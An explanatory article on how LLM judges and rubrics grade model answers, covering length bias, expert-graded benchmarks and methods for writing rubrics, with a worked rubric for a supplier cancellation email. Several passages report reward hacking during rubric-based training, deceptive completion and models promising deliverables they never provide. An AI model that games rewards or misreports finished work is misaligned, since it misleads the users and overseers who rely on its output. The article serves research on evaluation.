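Dubois and colleagues' main evidence that their correction improved AlpacaEval is that its ranking of models moved closer to Arena's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also favoured long answers, so the closer match suggests that the judge had favoured them even more than people did. The match doesn't show that the better-ranked models did more of the requested work. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may concentrate on surface features. Feuer and colleagues compared judges' preferences with a large set of standardised tests and found no correlation with the more concrete measures.

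### What Arena measures now

Since 2024, Arena has extended these corrections to include the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes. Arena warns that better answers may also tend to sound more positive, so correcting for tone has the same difficulty as correcting for length.

Developers can train a model on whatever voters like, but a correction can only cover features that somebody has thought to measure. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Arena about a version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered. Arena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

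Style control was still in use in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, andreferretti complained that a Gemini model from that year was missing from the data, and somebody from Arena added it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections from May 2026, for votes from ordinary chats that Arena had turned into contests partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

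Arena has also begun to measure what users do with the work. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on multi-step tasks using signals such as whether users download a file, express disapproval or try again. A download is closer to evidence of task completion than a vote for the nicer answer, though a user may download a polished file and find an error later.

These signals can also be faulty. One of them, steerability, originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September. In October it introduced an Alignment Index, whose failure signals include "deceptive completion". That month it also started using an LLM judge to decide whether a failed command was the model's fault, so judges still need to be checked even when the data comes from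 users' behaviour.

### Professional work that experts rejected

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's deliverable with a professional's without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

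Experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's, the best result of the seven models tested in 2025. Claude did especially well on appearance, including document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 ranked lower overall, although it was especially strong on accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly.

This could mean that graders rewarded polish over substance. But layout is part of what a client orders when they order slides, so a better-looking set can be better work. GPT-5 came first when the deliverable was plain text, which somewhat supports the second explanation. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks also tended to come from different occupations.

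They then grouped the experts' written reasons for preferring the professional's work. Failure to follow instructions fully was the most common reason overall and for Claude, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Gemini and Grok often promised a deliverable and didn't provide it, the same fault as in the supplier guide. Each loss had at most one label, so a deliverable that missed an instruction and also looked bad counted under only one reason.

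A second group of experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and roughly half acceptable but weaker. In the remaining 23% or so of cases, they thought GPT-5's work was better. A win rate therefore doesn't distinguish unusable work from usable work that a grader liked less.

Formatting errors could also damage the deliverable itself. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to inspect its files as images before submitting them. With this prompt, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to match each instruction about the deliverable to the part of its work that met it, so better formatting may not account for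 the whole gain in win rate.

The project also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To compare it with the experts, Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the professional's as 0, and a tie as 0.5. Then

agreement = average of 1 − |*H* − *A*|

where *H* is the expert's score and *A* is the automated grader's. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

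Both figures are low for a measure on which a grader that always declared a tie would get at least 50%, even though the small gap between them makes the grader look almost as good as an expert. The figures also depend on which models are in the test. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional's work over GPT-4o's would agree with them roughly 87% of the time. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own output. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

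### Judges and examiners in law

Legal exams provide another standard, because examiners decide whether a candidate's work is good enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts.

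The three models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but the official committee failed all of them on the written part. LLM judges given a reference answer often disagreed with the committee. The models' earlier results on past exams had also looked fairly good. The committee's decisions carry more weight than ordinary ratings because it applied the standard for human candidates, but one exam and three models are too few to estimate how often LLM judges make this mistake.

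A rubric can give most of its points to the work itself, as one for German law exams does. In these exams, a candidate has to name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts (called subsumption) and state the result. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) warn in *BenGER* that fluent writing can hide missing subsumption. Their benchmark has 596 exam cases, and its judge marks ten qualities. The seven that correspond to the prescribed steps carry 90 of the 100 points.

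An answer that earns no points for those seven qualities could get at most 10, far below the pass mark of 50. But because the points are added together, an answer can omit one step and still pass unless that step carries more than half of them. Nagl and colleagues found that leaving out the other three qualities, which carry 10 points in total, didn't change how the models ranked. Fluency could still have raised the marks for the legal steps, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

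To test the judge, three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.76, with a kappa of 0.60. Two judge models passed a statistical test for replacing a single reviewer, but that test used solutions written by people. Only 15 of the 45 solutions came from models alone, so there is less evidence of how well the judge grades the fluent machine-written answers it would score on a leaderboard or in training.

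Human graders are a noisy standard. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that law grades also rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. An LLM judge that agrees closely with such grades may have learned to reward those features too.

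Using several graders helps with random disagreement. The standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders' marks as

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one grader. Nagl describes a 1968 study of 17 American law professors in which one professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58. The formula gives 0.96 for the average of all 17, which is what the study found. For the three reviewers in *BenGER*, whose individual reliability was 0.63, it gives about 0.84. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that the graders share, such as a liking for long answers.

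### Clinicians in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five judge models with six clinicians. Both groups graded answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers, using 11 general criteria marked from 1 to 5. Some of the answers were written by models and some by other clinicians. The six clinicians were senior doctors with at least three years' experience, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the study that recruited them.

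A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected mark was almost certainly within 0.2 of theirs. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on 4 of the 11 criteria, and a weighted combination of three judges was equivalent on 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8.

Williams and colleagues also estimated how the odds of a higher mark changed when an answer was one standard deviation longer.

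| Grader | Change in the odds of a higher mark |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | × 1.11 |
| Clinicians | × 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | × 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | × 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | × 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 3.38 |

Claude's average marks were closest to the clinicians', but it favoured long answers much more than they did. GPT-5 treated length as the clinicians did but marked too harshly. A developer who chose a judge by average marks alone would therefore get the one with the stronger preference for length. These ratios don't show how much of that preference is a mistake, since a longer medical answer may contain more of what the health worker needs.

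Every judge except GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, but not about omissions. Williams and colleagues conclude that judges are better at spotting missing information than unnecessary information. The clinical-note experiments, where judges detected few omissions, don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. A judge can match clinicians' average marks without detecting omissions. If clinicians give 2 to an answer that omits a dose and 4 to one that includes it, and a judge gives 4 and 2, the averages match even though the judge ranked the answers in the wrong order.

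The clinicians' marks also have limits as a standard. Agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.53 between judges and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Clinicians also tended to give higher marks to other clinicians' answers than to models' answers, with 2.65 times the odds of a higher mark. This might be bias, or they might have recognised local knowledge that the models lacked.

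Judges have done better in other medical tests. Williams and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 of the specific yes-or-no criteria examined in HealthBench. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians, and a kappa of 0.852, when a judge sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories. Narrower decisions probably make agreement easier, but these studies also used different answers and graders, so they don't isolate the effect of the rubric.

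### One rubric or many small decisions

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found no clear improvement from splitting a rubric into smaller parts, even though specific decisions may be easier to agree on. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, their report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using an LLM judge on four sets of expert-graded answers, covering school essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make models produce harmful content.

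Giving the judge one rubric and asking for one score worked best. It reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with simpler baseline judges. Splitting the criteria into smaller ones consistently did worse. Using a model to refine the rubric, or software to optimise the prompt, often added noise or fitted the practice data too closely. Going through a list of items sometimes helped with smaller models and on tasks with long lists.

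The result agrees with the medical training experiments, where one overall mark produced a better model than a sum of separate marks. It appears to contradict the clinical-note experiments, where checking facts one at a time found more omissions. But Dev and colleagues measured how close, on average, a judge came to an expert's overall grade, and a judge can score well on that measure while missing the few answers that lack the deliverable.

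The report also says that its best judge did as well as non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison comes from a small pilot, and matching non-experts is a low standard for specialist work. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check judges against experts in the field before using them.

### Code that can be run

Tests can check code without relying on anyone's taste. A patch, or change to a program, fails its tests if it doesn't fix the bug, however well it is explained. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to check rubric scores on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues.

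One model explores the program's files, then writes a rubric for the issue. The criteria cover whether the patch changes the right files, meets the stated requirements, avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests, and should run without errors. A second model marks each criterion as passed or failed without running the code, and the score combines these marks by weight.

The scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the tests, where 0.5 is chance. The judges of incomplete medical answers reached at most 0.66 without the clinicians' own criteria. The two results are only loosely comparable, but one difference is that the rubric writer here could look up how the program worked, while the medical checklists relied on the model's own knowledge. When Raghavendra and colleagues removed the rubric writer's access to the program's files, the share of problems solved by the top-rated patch fell by 4.0 percentage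 points for one of the two models writing the patches and by 1.4 for the other.

With access, the top-rated of 16 patches passed the tests on 54.2% of problems for the stronger patch-writing model and 40.6% for the weaker one. Some of the remaining problems may have had no correct patch among the 16. Failing patches tended to lose points for changing the wrong files or missing requirements, but often scored well on avoiding shortcuts.

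Tests can also miss faults in a patch. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and considered 54% of the rubric's objections substantive. Some patches hid a symptom without fixing the cause of the bug, and others failed in unusual situations that the tests didn't cover. The remaining 46% were of little use, for example because the rubric required one particular fix. These percentages depend on a judgment about which objections matter, and they come only from cases where the rubric and the tests gave conflicting results, so they aren't an error rate for tests in general.

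Like a rubric, a test suite checks only what its writers included. For the supplier's email, a program could check that the text is no longer than 150 words and contains the order number and the word "cancel". A short guide that used the user's order as its example would pass all three checks and still leave the user without an email to send.

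## Studies of how to write rubrics that cover the task

The guide won under the original supplier rubric because that rubric had no criterion for the email. A person could have noticed the gap, but training uses thousands of requests, so developers usually have a language model write the rubrics. Researchers have tried several ways to get better criteria from these models. They measure success by whether a judge then picks the better answer, whether training produces a better model, or how much of an expert's rubric the criteria cover.

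### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

The simplest method is to show a model the request and ask for a rubric, but this can make a judge worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which labels the correct answer in each pair. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the requests alone. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to generic criteria that add noise. Ties may also have contributed, because two answers that meet the same number of criteria get the same total.

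Their own method gives the rubric writer eight sample answers to each request, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has six steps:

1. A model proposes criteria based on the request and the sample answers.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o.
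4. Another filter removes criteria that repeat or contradict others.
5. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected about 15 proposals.
6. A formula sets the weights so that closely related criteria don't count several times over.

| Rubric | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
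| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 64.8% |

For GPT-4o, most of the gain over having no rubric came from seeing sample answers. The full method reached 72.4% when all the samples came from Gemini, but only 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o. Gemini's answers may simply have shown GPT-4o what a correct answer looked like. The method might also help today's strongest judges less, since they already get nearly all of JudgeBench right.

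Shen and colleagues justify the filters and weights with an upper limit on the judge's error rate. In the simplest case, a rubric has *m* equally weighted criteria. Each favours the better answer by an average margin *μ*, with noise of variance *σ*², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation *ρ*. Then

P(wrong winner) ≤ exp(−*mμ*² / (2*σ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]))

If the criteria are independent (*ρ* = 0), each added criterion lowers the limit. If *ρ* is 0.5, going from 5 criteria to 20 helps only as much as going from about 1.7 independent criteria to 1.9. Using several criteria to check whether an answer is well organised therefore helps little more than using one.

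The formula assumes that *μ* is positive, meaning that each criterion tends to favour the better answer. In the supplier example, clarity, structure and tone all favour the guide. The weak-model filter might not remove these criteria, because GPT-4o's answers are probably both better and neater than Llama 3 8B's.

The splitting rule also weakens core criteria. If all eight sample answers contain an email, the method treats "contains an email" as too broad and adds narrower criteria. The original criterion can stay, but its share of the points shrinks. On JudgeBench, rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20, which would cut each criterion's share from 14% to 5% if all were weighted equally. A criterion that every good answer meets doesn't help rank good answers, but the supplier rubric needs one to reject the guide.

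Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3-4B. Its score on BiGGen Bench, a general test with criteria for each request, rose from 77.9% to 82.8%, and the instruction-following part of that score rose from 76.4% to 82.6%. When a model wrote the rubrics in the ordinary way from sample answers, the overall score reached 79.2%. The instruction-following gain is encouraging for task completion, although instruction following covers many requirements besides supplying the deliverable.

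### Comparing the two best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a rubric by comparing pairs of strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the request, and a judge uses it to score a pool of answers. GPT-4.1 then identifies how the two highest-scoring answers differ and adds or rewrites criteria to separate them. The process can repeat with the new rubric. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

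The reason for concentrating on the best answers is mathematical. Suppose the true quality of the untrained model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the rubric's rewards have the same spread but may rank the answers wrongly. Let *q*(*u*) be the true quality of an answer with reward *u*. After training, the expected quality is

∫ *q*(*u*) *e*<sup>*u*/*β*</sup> d*u* / (*β*(*e*<sup>1/*β*</sup> − 1)), with *u* running from 0 to 1

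where a smaller *β* lets training move the model further from its starting point. Because of the exponential, answers with high rewards count for much more than the rest. If *β* is 0.2, the top tenth of rewards carries about 40% of the total weight and the bottom half about 8%. By this reasoning, giving the guide 24 points out of 25 is a costly mistake, because training pushes hardest towards the answers at the top of the scale.

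To test the method, *Chasing the Tail* trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different kinds of answer pairs. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the same winner as the reference judge when both answers were strong, counting ties as wrong.

| Pairs used to improve the rubric | Win rate, general requests | Win rate, medical requests | Agreement on strong answers |
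|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| One, from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| One, from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| Four, from a stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| Four, from several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% |

Comparing better pairs of answers also delayed reward hacking. In longer medical runs, win rate began to fall after about 60 steps for models trained with the first rubric or with one comparison, and after about 160 steps for those trained with repeated comparisons of varied strong answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and picked the winners, so a preference for polished answers could have influenced both.

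When Shen and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o on JudgeBench, it reached 67.6%, below their own method's 73.3% but far above rubrics written from the request alone. However, it can fail to add a criterion for the deliverable, for much the same reason as their method. If the two best answers to the supplier request both contain an email, comparing them won't suggest a criterion that requires an email. If both are guides, GPT-4.1 will add criteria that separate a better guide from a worse one. The first rubric therefore has to require the email.

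The instructions for writing that first rubric give a useful test of importance. They tell GPT-4.1 to give a criterion the highest weight, 3, if failing it would frustrate the user, and the lowest, 1, if the user wouldn't mind. "Contains an email" clearly gets a 3. But an answer with no email could still make up the lost points by meeting three criteria with a weight of 1. *Chasing the Tail* acknowledges that a weighted average isn't the best way to combine the results.

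### Choosing criteria from a long list

A model may generate the right criterion and still leave it out of the finished rubric. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) argue in *The Coverage Selection Gap* that this is now a greater problem than failing to generate the criterion at all. They used 20 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work in which each task comes with source documents and a professionally written rubric. They developed their method on 16 tasks about reviewing companies and contracts, and tested it on the other four.

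GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in several ways. It read them freely, went through contracts one provision at a time, followed people and companies from one document to another, and checked for each stated fact whether the finished work should mention it. It also reviewed its criteria to restore missing figures and references. This produced 336 to 478 criteria per task, compared with 58 to 73 in the professionals' rubrics.

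The long lists covered 87.6% of the professionals' criteria on average. The average by type of task was 87.2%, compared with 78.2% when the same model wrote a rubric in one call. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while more searching of the same kinds added at most 1.5.

A rubric with 400 criteria is too long to be practical, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the criteria. They scored each one by its average similarity in meaning to the five criteria most like it, so criteria that the list repeated in different words ranked first. For comparison, they also selected criteria using the professional rubric, each time adding the criterion that covered the most rubric items not yet covered. This second method isn't useful in practice, because a developer who had the professional rubric could use it directly. The difference in coverage between the two selections measures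 how much the ranking loses.

| Criteria kept | Ranked without the professional rubric | Selected with it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% | 36.8 |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% | 57.3 |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 52.7 |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% | 34.5 |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% | 15.4 |

The large gap at 60 criteria doesn't establish that models in general are bad at selection. The ranking favours repeated requirements, so its top 60 criteria are likely to include many versions of the same few. A method that penalised duplicates might do much better. When Karkehabadi and colleagues had a language model prune the list, the balance of coverage and relevance got worse, but that tested which criteria to discard, not which 60 to put first. The rubric from a single GPT-5.6 Sol call also covered more than twice as much as the top 60, though it may have been a different length.

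The results come from only four test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also decided whether each criterion matched the professional's, and no human reviewer checked those decisions. Coverage counts every professional criterion equally, so a rubric could score 98% while missing the most important one.

For the supplier request, ranking by repetition might work well on the most obvious requirement, an email, since every kind of search would probably turn it up. It would do worse on a requirement that only one search turned up, such as a clause in the notes that requires cancellation by a certain date. Searching piece by piece can also miss requirements that apply to the work as a whole, which made up 15% of the missed requirements on one development task.

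### Changing the request to suit the rubric

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, argue that some requests are too open for anyone to write a precise rubric. "Explain machine learning" has so many good answers that the criteria must either be vague or demand points that a good answer could leave out. Their solution is to rewrite the training request and write its rubric together:

1. Four strong models answer the request, and the method extracts key points from their answers.
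2. A model rewrites the request as a specific scenario whose answer depends on one or two of those points.
3. A check discards rewrites that contradict themselves or give away the answer.
4. A model compares a strong answer with one from the model in training and writes criteria based on the differences. Explicit requirements in the request become critical criteria, with a weight of 3, while optional criteria have a weight of 1.
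5. A filter keeps requests on which the untrained model passes between 20% and 50% of the criteria.

Narrowing a request carelessly can produce a rubric that doesn't distinguish between answers. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. Without key points, the rewriting model changed this to a question about the limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sample answers then failed all six criteria, so the reward couldn't rank them. With key points, the model changed it to a request to assess a powerlifter with a given test result, and ten of the 13 resulting criteria separated the sample answers.

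*QUBRIC* trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 rewritten requests and removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives scores on difficult and creative requests from Arena-Hard and on IFEval's checkable requirements.

| Version | Difficult requests | Creative requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 68.6 | 51.2 | 80.4 |
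| Changes to wording only | 67.1 | 51.6 | 82.3 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 | 78.5 |
| Criteria written without a comparison | 71.1 | 53.9 | 82.7 |
| No filter for difficulty | 69.7 | 56.1 | 82.8 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 |

The full method gave the best answers on Arena-Hard, but every version followed checkable instructions less well than the model did before training. A model trained only on requirements that code could check showed the opposite pattern, scoring 89.4 on IFEval and 63.8 on difficult requests. The gain on difficult requests also depends on the judge. It fell from 5.5 points to 2.6 when *QUBRIC* repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

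Developers can rewrite requests only when they choose the requests themselves, as in training, and not when they grade answers to real users. Rewriting can also change the deliverable. One request was for an introductory slide presentation on automated software testing. After rewriting, the two sample criteria covered which tools to adopt and how to pair junior staff with experienced developers, and neither mentioned slides.

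### Checking completion separately from quality

The IFEval results are a reason not to rely on one score for everything. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, add small programs that check explicit requirements. A model reads the request, extracts requirements such as length limits, required words and numbers of items, and turns them into code. Because the model works from the request instead of the rubric, it can still write a check for a requirement that the rubric writer forgot.

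Each answer gets up to three scores between 0 and 1. The rubric score *s*<sub>r</sub> is a weighted sum, the overall score *s*<sub>g</sub> is a judge's general rating, and the code score *s*<sub>c</sub> is the share of checks that the answer passes. When the request has checkable requirements, the reward is

*R* = (*s*<sub>r</sub> + *s*<sub>c</sub> + *αs*<sub>g</sub>) / (2 + *α*)

where *α* sets the importance of the overall score. Weng and colleagues used *α* = 1 to rank finished answers in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier.

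| Scores used | All of RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 77.0 | 54.4 |
| Overall | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric and overall | 84.7 | 68.3 |
| Rubric, overall and code | 85.1 | 71.0 |

The code helped mainly where the request had exact requirements. The same was true in training. Adding the code raised a 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 65.7 to 69.2, but raised its score on a writing benchmark only from 58.4 to 59.3. The table also shows that a rubric and an overall rating work better together than either alone.

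The formula averages the checks with the other scores, so an answer that fails a check can still win. Suppose the guide scores 0.9 on both the rubric and overall quality, and the email scores 0.7 on both and passes every check. If the only check is a word limit that the guide breaks, the email wins by 0.80 to 0.60. If there are four checks and the guide fails one, the guide wins by 0.85 to 0.80. This kind of code also can't determine whether a text is an email that cancels an order.

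A separate judge can make that decision. AWS publishes the prompts for the judges in Amazon Bedrock, its service for running and evaluating language models. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, the AWS documentation page for one of these judges, has separate prompts for following instructions, completeness, correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. Under the instruction-following prompt, the judge must consider only the explicit instructions, "regardless of the overall quality or correctness of the response". It answers "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable", and "Not applicable" produces no score.

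This prompt lists the type of content requested among the explicit instructions, and distinguishes a request for the body of an email from a request for its subject line. A judge that follows it should give the guide in the supplier example a "No", however good the advice is. An answer with both an email and some advice can still get a "Yes", because the prompt allows extra material.

But AWS tells the judge to answer "Yes" if a response is purely evasive, without even a partial answer. A refusal to write the email would therefore pass. An email with the wrong order number might pass too, because the judge has to ignore factual accuracy. The completeness prompt covers part of this gap, since the judge must check whether the response fulfils the main request. However, the judge must also go by overall intent when a response gives relevant information without directly answering, and a lenient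 judge could use that rule to accept the guide. A developer who wants to use the instruction-following prompt as a gate should change the rule on evasive answers and name the deliverable.

### A new rubric for the supplier's email

A developer can combine these methods to write a better rubric for the supplier request. Suppose the user's notes name the supplier and give the order number, 4471.

The developer starts by listing the requirements. The user explicitly asked for a 150-word email to the supplier that cancels the order, and also expects it to identify the order and agree with the notes. Two results support this step. Fox and colleagues found that judges caught more omissions when they worked from a list, and Karkehabadi and colleagues found more requirements by searching in several ways. Rubrics written from requests alone did badly on JudgeBench, but the requests there don't reveal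 the correct answer, whereas this one names the deliverable.

Next, the developer marks as core the requirements that the email would be useless without. It has to be an email, go to the right supplier, cancel the order and identify it. Length isn't core, because the user could still send an email of 160 words. It would be core if the supplier's web form cut messages off at 150 words. This step is a recommendation based on reasoning. *QUBRIC* and *Chasing the Tail* both give more weight to important criteria, but neither tested how well people or models choose the core ones.

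Each requirement then gets one criterion, which includes the facts the judge needs. "Identifies order 4471" is easier to mark than "identifies the correct order". *QUBRIC* provides some experimental support for this. It compared four judges with a reference judge and found average agreement (kappa) of 0.72 on criteria that contained the necessary facts and 0.61 on criteria that left the judge to supply them, though the second figure comes from only 59 judgments.

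The criteria should also refer to the email rather than the answer as a whole. The guide got 5 out of 5 for tone under the original rubric, but it can't earn points for "the email's wording is polite" if it contains no email. This recommendation is based on reasoning.

Weng and colleagues' results support using code to count the words and search for the order number. The code has to examine only the email, so the judge first copies the email out of the answer, and the code confirms that the copied text appears there. The copying step is a recommendation based on reasoning. It also makes the judge identify an actual email before giving credit for one.

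An email must meet the core criteria to pass. The experimental support for this rule comes from a related task, clinical notes, where Fox and colleagues found that a similar rule caught more omissions than averaging did. Rechecking each failure, as their procedure does, should reduce the number of good emails that the rule wrongly rejects.

Finally, the developer limits the criteria about form to what the user asked for. The rubric gives no points for headings, checklists or advice around the email. A judge of overall quality sees only the request, the notes and the email copied from the answer. Hiding the rest of the answer is a recommendation based on reasoning, while Weng and colleagues' comparison supports combining an overall rating with specific criteria.

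| Criterion | Checked by | Role | Email | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contains the full text of an email | Judge | Core | Met | Not met |
| The email addresses the supplier named in the notes | Judge | Core | Met | Not met |
| The email says that the user is cancelling the order | Judge | Core | Met | Not met |
| The email identifies order 4471 | Code, then judge | Core | Met | Not met |
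| Every order detail in the email matches the notes | Judge | 3 points | Met | Not met |
| The email has no more than 150 words | Code | 2 points | Met | Not met |
| The email's wording is polite, with no insults or sarcasm | Judge | 1 point | Met | Not met |

The score is

gate × (*s*<sub>r</sub> + *s*<sub>g</sub>) / 2

where the gate is 1 if the answer meets every core criterion and 0 otherwise, *s*<sub>r</sub> is the share of the six points earned, and *s*<sub>g</sub> is the overall rating of the email. The plain email earns all six points. If the overall judge gives it 7 out of 10 because the writing is ordinary, it scores (1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.85. The guide scores 0. Before using the rubric, the developer should still test it on answers that are known to fail.

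The criterion about matching the notes isn't core, but it is worth its three points. In *QUBRIC*'s experiments with a shopping assistant, training on request-specific criteria alone raised average helpfulness from 54.8 to 69.7, but it also raised the rate of invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults cut that rate to 7.7%, with helpfulness at 68.8.

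### Valid alternatives and unclear requests

The more exact a criterion is, the more likely a good answer is to fail it by taking a different approach. *QUBRIC* gives an example in which a narrowed request asked for code to set up a form, and three criteria required one way of doing it. All the sample answers failed those criteria because they used another valid method. A criterion drawn from a single strong answer is especially risky, since it may describe incidental features of that answer instead of what the user needs.

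In the supplier example, requiring the email to ask for written confirmation would be a mistake of this kind, because the user didn't request that, even though many good emails would include it. The criterion for identifying the order could have the same fault if it accepted only the order number. So the code searches for 4471 first, and if the number is missing, the judge decides whether other details, such as the date and contents, would let the supplier find the order. If the user's notes gave no number, a clearly marked blank should pass too.

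The developer can look for such faults by scoring several different good answers, then loosen any criterion that rejects one for a reason the user wouldn't care about. In *Chasing the Tail*, 5.6% of GPT-4.1's changes to rubrics broadened a criterion to accept more approaches. Pairs of answers from the weaker model led to such changes somewhat more often than pairs from the stronger one, so the sample answers shouldn't all come from the best model available.

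Loosening the judge's standards instead of the criterion can make the judge pass responses that should fail. *QUBRIC* compared five judges' decisions with human decisions on 100 criteria. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. With a gate, the lenient judge would be more likely to let guides through, and the strict one would reject more usable emails.

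Writing a rubric is harder when the request doesn't make the deliverable clear. "Can you help me cancel this order?" could be a request for an email, a list of steps or something to say on the phone. A gate that requires an email would reject two reasonable answers. *QUBRIC* found that judges disagreed on 17.6% of decisions for the quarter of requests with the most varied sample answers, and on 12.1% for the quarter with the least varied. The overall correlation between answer variety and disagreement was weak (0.10).

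For unclear requests, the gate can accept any deliverable that the user might reasonably have meant, or a short question asking which one they want. This recommendation also rests on reasoning, and sample answers can help the developer decide when to apply it. If strong models answer the same request with five emails and three guides, the request probably doesn't make clear which one the user wants, and a gate that accepts only emails would fail three answers that the user might have welcomed.
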